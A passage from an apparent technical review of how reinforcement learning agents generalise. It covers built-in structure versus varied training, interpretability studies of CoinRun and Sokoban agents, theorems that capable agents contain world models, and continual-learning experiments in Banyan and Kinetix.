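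The best agents that placed blocks relative to other objects earned up to 1.7 times as much reward as the best agents that used coordinates, and up to 2.4 times as much at the hardest level. The most structured agents also used a different learning algorithm from the rest, so the graph may not account for all of their advantage. Still, the other agents trained on the same kinds of scenes, so a lack of variety cannot explain why they did worse.

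### An agent that separates the order of goals from their locations

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the order of subgoals. In its task, which comes from an experiment with rodents, an agent in a maze has to visit four locations, A, B, C and D, in order and then start again at A. The locations change between layouts, but the order stays the same.

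The agent has two levels. The upper level learns the cycle from A to D, which the researchers call a schema, and the lower level navigates the maze. A separate table records which place in the maze corresponds to each letter. In a new layout, the agent can keep the schema and relearn only this table. The agent uses active inference rather than standard reinforcement learning. In active inference, an agent predicts the results of its actions with a probabilistic model and chooses actions likely to produce the outcomes it prefers.

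One version learned the schema from 50,000 random steps in a single layout, then quickly reached near-optimal performance in 39 new ones. A comparison agent with the same lower level but no schema tended to learn a separate cycle of places for each layout. After training on 20 layouts, with 10,000 steps in each, it generalised little to the other 20. When it trained on all 40, it matched the schema agent's average performance but failed to settle on a solution in three of them.

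In this task, training on one layout with the right design worked about as well as training on every layout. The agent learned the order of the goals for itself, but Van de Maele and colleagues supplied the division into two levels, which separated order from location, and trained the lower level on the maze beforehand.

### Observation formats

The design of an agent also includes what it can observe. Nie, Lan and colleagues tested this with language models in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (October 2026). The models had to carry out 16 operations on tables, such as sorting and filtering. At each step, they chose one of two suggested operations and wrote the command for it. In the full format, they received the contents of every table produced so far. In the compact format, they received the names of all the tables but only the contents needed for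 the correct next operation.

The researchers trained the models on examples of correct actions, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. Both formats used the same training tasks and correct actions. The table shows how many of 50 held-out tasks the models completed. The results for the model with 1.7 billion parameters come from three training runs, and those for the model with 8 billion come from one.

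| Model and training format | Tested with full format | Tested with compact format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, full | 35 to 49 | 24 to 50 |
| 1.7 billion, compact | 0 in every run | 50 in every run |
| 8 billion, full | 50 | 50 |
| 8 billion, compact | 0 | 49 |

The models trained on the compact format had learned to solve the task only in that format. This may be partly because the format gives away information. A model could learn to choose the operation whose input table is visible, but that strategy stops working when every table is visible.

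This cannot be the whole explanation, because the failure also appeared in a second task where both suggested operations used the same table. The correct choice depended on whether that table contained a negative number. Models trained on the compact format chose correctly in all 50 pairs of test cases in that format, but in only nine in the full format. Models trained on the full format did no better than chance even in that format. The simpler observations therefore let models learn the choice within the training budget, but what they learned did not transfer well to the full format.

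Nie and colleagues also trained a model on a mix of the two formats. This model completed all ten test tasks in the compact format but only one in the full format, where a model trained only on the full format completed eight. This is weak evidence against variety, because it comes from a single training run with half as many examples in each format. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments, training a larger model on compact observations improved its choice of individual actions in both formats. The effect of a format therefore depends on the task and on how the researchers simplify the observations.

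### Stored commands and stored advice

The form in which an agent stores its experience can also affect transfer when its weights stay fixed. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with coding agents. For each new task, the system retrieved three memories from other coding benchmarks and added them to the agent's instructions. The agents were not trained, so the results concern the use of retrieved text rather than what reinforcement learning teaches a network.

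The researchers stored the same past attempts in four forms. Trajectories contained the agent's commands and their results, and workflows contained only the commands worth reusing. Summaries described what happened and why the attempt succeeded or failed. Insights gave general advice without mentioning particular files. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts, on average and on the two benchmarks where trajectories reduced performance.

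| Memory | Average of six benchmarks | TerminalBench2 | MLGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.667 |
| Trajectories | 0.534 | 0.270 | 0.583 |
| Workflows | 0.538 | 0.348 | 0.583 |
| Summaries | 0.546 | 0.371 | 0.667 |
| Insights | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.750 |

More abstract memories helped more on average, but the differences are small. The averages correspond to 257 of 491 tasks solved without memories, 262 with trajectories and 275 with insights. On MLGym-Bench, agents solved one fewer of the 12 tasks with trajectories than without memories.

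Stored commands can mislead an agent. In one attempt, an agent used the record of a house-price prediction task to guide its first steps, followed it blindly and ran into an error. In another, an agent had a stored insight that it should inspect the evaluation requirements first, and it solved its task.

Kim and colleagues also compared insights with one another, to separate the effect of abstraction from that of the memory's form. The more general insights led to an average score of 0.534 on three benchmarks, and the more task-specific ones to 0.523. Performance also generally improved as the memories came from more kinds of coding task, so variety and abstraction both seemed to help.

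### When the designer guesses wrong

Researchers who favour varied training can reply that built-in structure helps only if the designer has guessed the right structure. For example, the schema agent struggled with a second version of its task, in which the goals were A, B, C and B again, with both visits to B at the same location. After reaching B, the agent could not tell whether to go to C or back to A. It reached near-optimal performance only after Van de Maele and colleagues changed its upper level to allow two separate versions of the same state.

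Options can fail in a similar way. An agent that has only options for reaching doorways cannot reliably reach a goal in the middle of a room. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that opens only if someone pushes and jiggles it. A rigid door-opening skill would fail there, while an agent that chose its own low-level movements might get the door open.

Even correct options can slow learning if they are available in the wrong place. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) trained four agents in a grid of four rooms, where the goal was near a corner of the last room. One agent had only single moves, and another also had perfect options for reaching each doorway from anywhere. That agent learned the slowest of the four, because whenever it tried an option at random in the last room, the option took it back to a doorway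 at least five steps from the goal.

The options did speed up learning when they were unavailable in the last room or when the agent received them only after 20 episodes. But a designer has to know where the goal is in order to block them in the right room. Jong and colleagues also questioned some of the benefits that earlier studies had attributed to options. Agents in those studies often learned their options by replaying stored experience, and replaying it without creating any options improved learning just as much.

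Varied training still requires guesses, because someone has to decide what the scenarios will contain. Justesen's Frogs generator, for example, never put a river in the starting row. Such a gap may be easier to fix than a limit in the agent's design, since a designer can add rivers there without changing the agent. The original schema agent still struggled with the repeated goal after practising on 40 layouts, because its upper level could not represent the difference between the two visits.

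## Whether varied training produces structure or a larger store of memorised responses

An agent can do well in scenarios it never trained on by memorising responses, without learning the structure of its task. This can happen when the training scenarios cover the possibilities so densely that nearly every situation in a new scenario resembles one the agent has already seen.

This could happen even in the key-and-door room, which has six squares on each side of its wall. If the layout varies, the door can be in any of three places, the goal in any of six and the key in any of six. The agent can start in any of the five other squares on the key's side, facing any of four directions, which gives 2,160 arrangements. A lookup agent trained on 2,000 of them would probably solve most of the other 160, because it would have passed through most of the same positions while exploring similar rooms.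 Its generalisation gap, like the rule agent's, would be close to zero.

Test scores alone therefore can't show whether varied training teaches an agent rules or just makes it memorise more responses. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence inside trained networks, and have tried to prove what a capable agent must have learned.

### Features inside CoinRun agents

In 2020, researchers examined an agent that had played CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, with a newly generated level in every episode. They took the third of the network's five convolutional layers and grouped its activity into a few patterns, called features. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward. Some features responded to coins, and others to enemies, the ends of platforms or buzzsaws, which kill the character on contact.

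To check that the agent used these features, the researchers edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the share the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. The original agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

The researchers then trained agents on fixed sets of levels, two agents for each size of set. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each of eight features from each agent responded consistently to the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a way that made sense. The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest of the four judgements in the last column. Every agent solved more than 99% of its training levels.

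| Training levels | New levels solved (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4 to 53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6 to 23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10 to 21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54 to 90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70 to 96 |

The agent with 100 training levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes. The value estimate discounts the reward for reaching the coin by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to succeed in $k$ steps, the correct estimate, as a share of the full reward, is

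$$V = 0.999^k$$

This is 0.90 with 100 steps to go and 0.95 with 50. An agent that recognises its level can produce this smooth rise without checking for hazards, and the estimate of the agent trained on 100 levels did rise smoothly. The features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. The estimate of the agent trained on unlimited levels depended more on the objects on the screen. It once dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, when the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw.

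### The diversity hypothesis

These results led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training scenarios vary enough at that level. An agent does not need a general feature for something that never changes. Variation does not guarantee that a feature will form, however, because the agent must also need the feature for its task.

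CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found clear features for objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features for these seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours. The rules of movement and collision never change, and the higher-level features mixed combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher. If the hypothesis is right, the same agent can learn structure in the aspects of the game that vary and memorise the rest.

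The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The scoring was subjective, and the two judges could sometimes guess from the smoothness of an agent's value estimate how many levels it had trained on. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the result. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on new levels rose by 11 points, but the share of interpretable features did not rise. Either agents can generalise somewhat better without such features, or the scores are too noisy to detect a small change.

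Recognising objects is also only part of learning a task. An agent could detect every buzzsaw and still have memorised what to do for each common arrangement of buzzsaws and platforms. A representation of what will happen next, and in what order, would be stronger evidence that the agent has learned structure.

### A puzzle that requires planning

Sokoban is a good place to look for such a representation. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network called DRC that learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers did not build in a model of how moves change the board. Its memory has the shape of the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The version that later researchers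 studied most updates this memory three times before each move.

After training on 900,000 levels, DRC solved 99% of unseen ones. Even without inner walls, four boxes and four targets can be placed on separate squares of an eight-by-eight board in about $3 \times 10^{11}$ ways, so DRC can't have memorised most boards. It could still have memorised smaller patterns that recur on many boards.

When Guez and colleagues made their agent stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, giving its network more time to compute, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. This is a sign that the agent had learned more than memorised responses, which would not normally improve with extra computing time.

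The number of training levels and the network's design both affected generalisation. With 10,000 levels, the generalisation gap was 6.5 points for the main network and 33.5 points for a smaller version that updates a single layer once per move. Agents trained on 1,000 levels solved fewer levels even in training.

### Reading the agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether DRC plans. They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

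They first looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, namely the four directions and "never". The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to compute a score for each value $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

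Here $g$ is the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and $w_k$ is a set of learned weights. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. On levels outside the training set, these probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the information was in the agent's memory and the probe did not have to compute it.

This alone would not distinguish planning from memorising, since anyone who can see the list agent's list can also read off its future moves. How the agent arrives at a plan on a new board matters more. The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When it stood still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted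 its later moves steadily more accurately. The revised plans are selected examples, but the improvement with time is an average over 1,000 episodes.

To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route:

$$g' = g + w_{\text{never}}$$

They also added the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the percentage of interventions that succeeded across 200 levels of each type, with random weights of similar size for comparison.

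| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time.

### How the network builds a plan

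*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found similar plans in a separately trained DRC agent. On hard levels, a probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action accordingly in 49% of cases. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7%, although Bush and colleagues had steered their own agent's route almost every time. This may be partly because the agent's planned route matters only when it is not pushing a box.

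This agent sometimes walked in a circle before committing to a push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The circles give the network time to compute.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Of the 96 numbers that the network's three layers store for each square, 59 represent planned movements. A high value of a "right" number, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in the following way:

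1. It marks a first move next to each box and a last move next to each target.
2. Fixed weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a box leaves a square to the right, the weights continue the plan on the next square to the right.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and cancel it, so that another route can take over.
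4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers erased what the 59 planning numbers carried over from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. Four other networks that they had trained independently also had weights for extending routes and choosing between them.

The weights in the second step represent where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the rules of Sokoban. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. When the researchers strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. A table of memorised responses would not extend to a much larger board in this way.

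It is less clear whether the agent searches for the best plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not, because they found no estimate of how good each plan was. The competing routes in the 2025 analysis are closer to the search that Bush and colleagues described. But the agent does not seem to compare route lengths. It prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

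AI systems have since recovered many of these findings. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether agents of its kind form internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the paper by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the team recovered an average of 8.3 of them without web access. It did best at finding the planning information and missed that plans grow from both ends. The AI models may have seen the original paper in training, but recall is unlikely to be the main explanation, because other systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

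The evidence from less puzzle-like environments is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to find food and water in large generated arenas. The agents could see only a small part of an arena at a time. In new arenas, they explored in widening loops and later returned directly to food they had found. The researchers also trained decoders to read past and future positions from the agents' memory. However, the researchers had trained some of the agents to predict their own position, and decoding does not show that an agent uses the information.

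The Sokoban results show that reinforcement learning can produce a general procedure, but they don't show that varied levels caused it, because all the agents whose internals researchers examined had trained on the set of 900,000 levels. A comparison with agents trained on 1,000 levels would show whether plans depend on variety, as the comparison in CoinRun did for objects. DRC's design also helped, because its convolutional layers treat a box the same way on every square.

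### A proof that general agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training.

A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem concerns a single environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as input and makes no random choices.

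A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the key, then reach the door", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

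This must hold for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$. With $\delta = 0.3$, for example, the agent must succeed at least 70% as often as the best possible agent.

The proof uses goals that offer the agent a kind of bet. Suppose that the door in the grid room sticks, so that toggling it opens it with probability 0.7, and that the agent can close it and try again. The agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

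- turn left first, and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next ten attempts
- turn right first, and then have it open on more than $k$

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely outcome. With $k = 6$, turning left succeeds 35% of the time and turning right 65%, so it should turn right. With $k = 7$, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it should turn left. An observer who sees the agent switch at seven out of ten can estimate the probability as 0.7 without looking inside the agent.

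An agent with $\delta = 0.3$ has to switch at the same point. The worse choice would succeed only 54% as often as the better one for $k = 6$, and 62% as often for $k = 7$, and both figures are below the required 70%. Repeating the procedure for every action and pair of states yields a complete world model, whose errors satisfy

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

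where $\hat P$ is the estimate. For a probability of 0.7 and $\delta = 0.3$, the error is at most 0.17 with $n = 21$ and at most 0.03 with $n = 601$. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. If the goal is to have the door open one step from now, toggling is the best choice whether it works 70% of the time or 10%, as long as no other action works more often, so the agent's choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned any of the transition probabilities.

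They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of goals the agent could handle with low average regret. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret on a chosen set of goals.

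### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent makes no random choices. If it does randomise, an observer can record which first action it takes more often. This requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet an observer would learn nothing from its choices. For a fixed $\delta$, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise.

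Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that can't fully observe the state, and called this extension "somewhat counterintuitive" because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. There is also no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the attempts that the bet requires. It only needs to know which side of the bet is likelier. The extension depends heavily on how the goals are defined, because if they referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden transitions.

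Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the information in an agent's policy, not how the agent stores or uses it. The lookup agent could store the correct first move for each bet about the sticking door, and an observer could still work out the probability from its answers. An agent with memorised responses can therefore have a world model in this sense. Storing an answer for every possible goal would be impractical, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof uses only a small set of them. The Sokoban research is better evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions, though for only one kind of network.

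The regret bound is also very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any $\delta$ below one, an imperfect deterministic agent that considers only the current state and the goal will violate the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best on each of 100 subgoals in a row completes the whole sequence only 37% as often.

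Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the guarantee for the whole environment with one for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, that transition's probability can be estimated from the agent's choices, with an error of order $1/n$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. An agent might have an accurate model of the locked door and a poor one of a corner it never needs. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can be used to check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but not to discover the rules of an unknown one.

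The original theorem covers many goals in one environment, whereas CoinRun and Sokoban agents pursue one goal across many levels. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment, including knowledge of what causes what.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) considered an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that state. For example, suppose that the yellow key opens the door in some rooms and the blue key in others, and that the rooms look identical. An agent that has tried the yellow key and failed must remember this, or it will try the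 same key again. The proof assumes that any good policy passes through the state and that the wrong action there is clearly worse.

These theorems all assume an agent that already performs well on many goals or in many environments, and none shows that training will produce one.

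## Which kinds of variation help, and when more variation hurts

Counting scenarios, as researchers did with Procgen's levels, doesn't show how the scenarios differ. Seth and colleagues built Banyan, a grid world in which researchers can vary layouts, objects and the order of subgoals separately. Their June 2026 results support varied training when an agent's tasks change once, but also show a drawback when the tasks keep changing.

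### Three kinds of variety in Banyan

An agent in Banyan makes a goal object by following a recipe that it can't see. For example, it might have to transform a red ball into a blue box and then put the box next to a green key, which merges the two into the goal. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid that contains walls and the recipe's starting objects. It observes the whole grid and a description of the goal. It earns a reward of 1 for finishing and small rewards for picking up objects that the recipe needs. Some pairs of objects merge into something useless when they touch, which ends the episode with a reward of −1.

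The outcome of combining or transforming particular objects is the same in every task. Tasks differ in the following respects:

| What varies | Example of a change | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The walls and objects are in other places | The whole recipe |
| Object assignment | The recipe starts from a yellow ball and needs a purple key | The order of the steps |
| Topology | The agent has to merge two objects first and transform the result | What it knows about individual objects |

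Recipes have up to six levels. Every set of tasks includes short recipes that are part of the longer ones, so easy tasks prepare the agent for hard ones.

### A single change of tasks

Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks for 100 million steps and then switched to a second set without resetting the network. They varied one axis at a time in the first set, using 1 to 10,000 layouts, 1 to 10,000 object assignments, or 1 to 256 topologies. The second set contained only new items on the same axis. The number of training steps was the same however varied the first set was.

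They measured the effect of the switch with the transfer gap:

$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$$

Here $S_{\text{start}}(d_i)$ is the agent's success rate when it starts on set $i$, and $S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$ is its success rate when it finishes the previous set. An agent that finishes the first set at 0.8 and starts the second at 0.3 has a transfer gap of −0.5. The agent has not yet trained on the second set, so the transfer gap is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed. As with the generalisation gap, an agent that fails at both sets has a gap of zero.

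More variety on any of the three axes brought the gap closer to zero for both PPO and PQN. PQN, like DQN, estimates the value of each action. When the first set was more varied, PQN's value estimates also had smaller errors at the start of the second set.

The axes differed in how training on the second set affected performance on the first. The researchers measured this as backward transfer, which is the agent's success rate on the first set after training on both, minus its success rate right after training on the first. A negative value means the agent has forgotten some of what it learned. More topologies clearly improved backward transfer, while more layouts or object assignments had no visible effect. Seth's team argue that this is because only a new topology requires a new order of steps. An agent that trains on many topologies therefore has to learn more about how steps fit together,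 and practising new topologies may improve its grasp of the old ones.

This difference between the axes may be specific to Banyan. The researchers also tested PPO in PointMass, where an agent moves a point around a flat arena and merges objects at a special station. They varied only the number of object assignments, from 1 to 1,000. As the number increased, the transfer gap shrank from about −0.95 to −0.5, and backward transfer rose from about −0.8 to 0. This variety prevented forgetting but did not make the agent better at its earlier tasks.

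### Nine changes in a row

The researchers next trained PPO agents on ten sets in turn, for 100 million steps per set. They increased the numbers of layouts and topologies together, so 16 of each gave 256 combinations at the deepest level and 256 of each gave 65,536. The sets shared no layouts or deepest topologies.

With 16 layouts and topologies, the agent kept getting better at learning new sets. Its success rate at the end of training was 0.69 on the first set and 0.94 on the tenth. The final success rate on the tenth set fell as the number of layouts and topologies increased, to 0.89 with 32, 0.87 with 64, 0.83 with 128 and 0.81 with 256.

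At the highest variety, the agent started each new set about as well as it had finished the last one, but then hardly improved. Its success was 0.79 at the end of the third set and 0.81 at the end of the tenth. Meanwhile, its success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93, although it had not trained on that set for 900 million steps.

Seth and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps improving at what all the sets have in common, and so learns less of what is particular to each new one. This can't fully explain the results, because the tenth set shares the common structure too, so success on the first and tenth sets should have risen about equally. The agent ended up 12 points better on the first set, which suggests that it had retained something specific to that set. The researchers hypothesise a "primacy bias", in which the features an agent learns early shape everything it learns later,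 but they have not tested this.

Lack of practice may also contribute to the plateau. An episode lasts at most 256 steps, and about a sixth of episodes use the deepest recipes, so 100 million steps allow at least 65,000 attempts at them. That is about 250 attempts per combination with 16 layouts and 16 topologies, but only about one with 256 of each. More training on each set might reduce the plateau. The numbers of layouts and topologies increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them causes it.

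The researchers tried several remedies, and none restored steady improvement at the highest variety:

- Continual backpropagation replaces parts of the network that have little influence, so that it does not lose its ability to learn.
- Replay returns to an earlier set after each new one, which adds 20% to the training.
- Multi-head policies have a separate output layer for each set, so that learning one set can't overwrite the choice of actions in another.
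- A transformer, which can look back at earlier steps directly, replaced the recurrent memory.
- Sixteen combinations of network sizes tested whether the agent was short of capacity.

With multi-head policies, success dropped to about 0.1 at every switch, and the benefit to earlier sets disappeared. Sharing an output layer therefore seems important for carrying structure from one set to the next. The researchers tried the remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work.

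### The same cost in a physics world

Banyan's recipes are unusually regular, so the researchers repeated the experiment in *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a less structured environment. Kinetix generates two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. This rule covers tasks as different as walking, grasping and pinball.

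Kinetix shows that random variety can contain little to learn from. Most random scenes are either trivial or impossible. The generator discards those that solve themselves when the agent does nothing, but it has no practical way to recognise the impossible ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore selected training scenes by their learnability:

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's current success rate in a scene. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds.

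The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps and tested them on scenes that people had designed. Without further training, the agents solved most of the small scenes and some of the medium ones. On the large scenes, they improved slowly and unevenly. The researchers suspect that complex random scenes are more often impossible to solve, which would give the agents less useful experience.

Seth and colleagues trained an agent on ten sets of small Kinetix scenes, one after another. With 256 scenes per set, the agent kept improving from one set to the next but forgot much of what it had learned on the first. With 65,536 scenes per set, its progress levelled off, but its success rate on the first set rose after it had moved on to later sets. The trade-off thus occurs in Kinetix as well as in Banyan's recipes, although success rates in Kinetix were lower throughout.

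### More examples of a rule and more rules

Adding topologies gives an agent more examples to learn from, but also more orders of steps to learn. In *Internalized Experience* (November 2026), Long, Dai and colleagues studied similar effects separately. They trained small language models on recorded actions using supervised learning, so their results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

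In their artificial worlds, each type of action is possible only under certain conditions and changes the state in a fixed way. They varied the breadth of the training data by recording actions from 50 to 1,600 different starting examples. The number of training steps stayed the same, so models with more examples saw each one less often. As the number of examples increased, accuracy at identifying possible actions in new situations rose from 39.0% to 61.8%, with most of the gain by 800 examples. Accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 20.8% to 46.3%. Breadth also helped in 12 of 13 established planning problems.

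More types of action had the opposite effect. Accuracy at identifying possible actions fell from 88.1% to 65.1% as the number of types rose from 5 to 20. Models also had to predict the next state in 200 questions about five types of action that all of them had learned. The rules for these five never changed, but accuracy fell from 98.7% to 47.7% when a model had to learn 15 other types as well. This may be partly because a fixed training budget leaves less practice for each type.

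Varying the length of the recordings also helped. Models trained only on sequences of 16 actions predicted the final state correctly in 64.4% of tests, averaged over different lengths. Models trained on sequences of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions reached 99.0%, despite training on 30% less text. Almost all of the difference came from the shorter tests, so the models trained only on long sequences had not learned rules that applied at any length.

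These results suggest that variety helps most when new examples illustrate rules the learner already needs. They don't show whether the benefit comes from more scenarios or from a wider range of states, because the additional starting examples provided both.

### Mixing whole environments

Training on several environments adds new rules as well as new examples. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026) is a study by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, who collected 200 visual environments, including puzzles, board games and a first-person version of the key-and-door room. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on increasingly large subsets of these environments. With the total amount of training fixed, adding kinds of environment did not steadily improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

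When the total number of training samples is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice in each. A repeat of the experiment therefore used 256 samples per environment, so that the total grew with the number of environments. Success in training environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. In held-out environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. Fewer samples per environment therefore can't be the only reason that more environments hurt.

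Zhu and colleagues also tested models on six puzzles, each in two forms, one with pictures and one with the same information as text. For each form, they trained a separate model on each puzzle and one model on all six. With text, the separate models averaged 70.4% and the model trained on all six averaged 69.5%, a relative drop of 1.3%. With pictures, the averages were 48.4% and 43.2%, a relative drop of 10.7%.

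The researchers attribute the larger drop to stronger negative transfer between the visual puzzles, but their results support this only in part. They tested each separate model on the five puzzles it had not trained on, which gives 30 comparisons with the original model for pictures and 30 for text. Training on another puzzle reduced success in nine of the visual comparisons and six of the text ones, but the largest loss was smaller with pictures (2.9 points) than with text (5.5 points). Nearly half of the drop from mixing the visual puzzles came from a small sudoku, where success fell from 72.9% to 59.1%. The mixed model also had only a sixth as much practice on each puzzle as the separate models, which may matter more when a model has to learn to read pictures.

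Training on a mix of puzzles worked less well than training a specialist for each one, but much better than using the original model, which averaged 22.1% with pictures. Training on some puzzles also improved performance on others. For example, training on rotating a grid of numbers raised success at reading such a grid in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on the spiral task itself did.

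### Choosing environments by the abilities they need

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of environments that would teach more than the full collection. They recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by Qwen3-VL-4B and half by the stronger Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5 broke the attempts down into abilities, such as "identifying the target position", and merged those that meant the same, which left 72 core abilities.

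The selection starts with an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds the environment $e$ with the highest gain:

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{Coverage}(e,S) - \text{Redundancy}(e,S) - \text{Conflict}(e,S)$$

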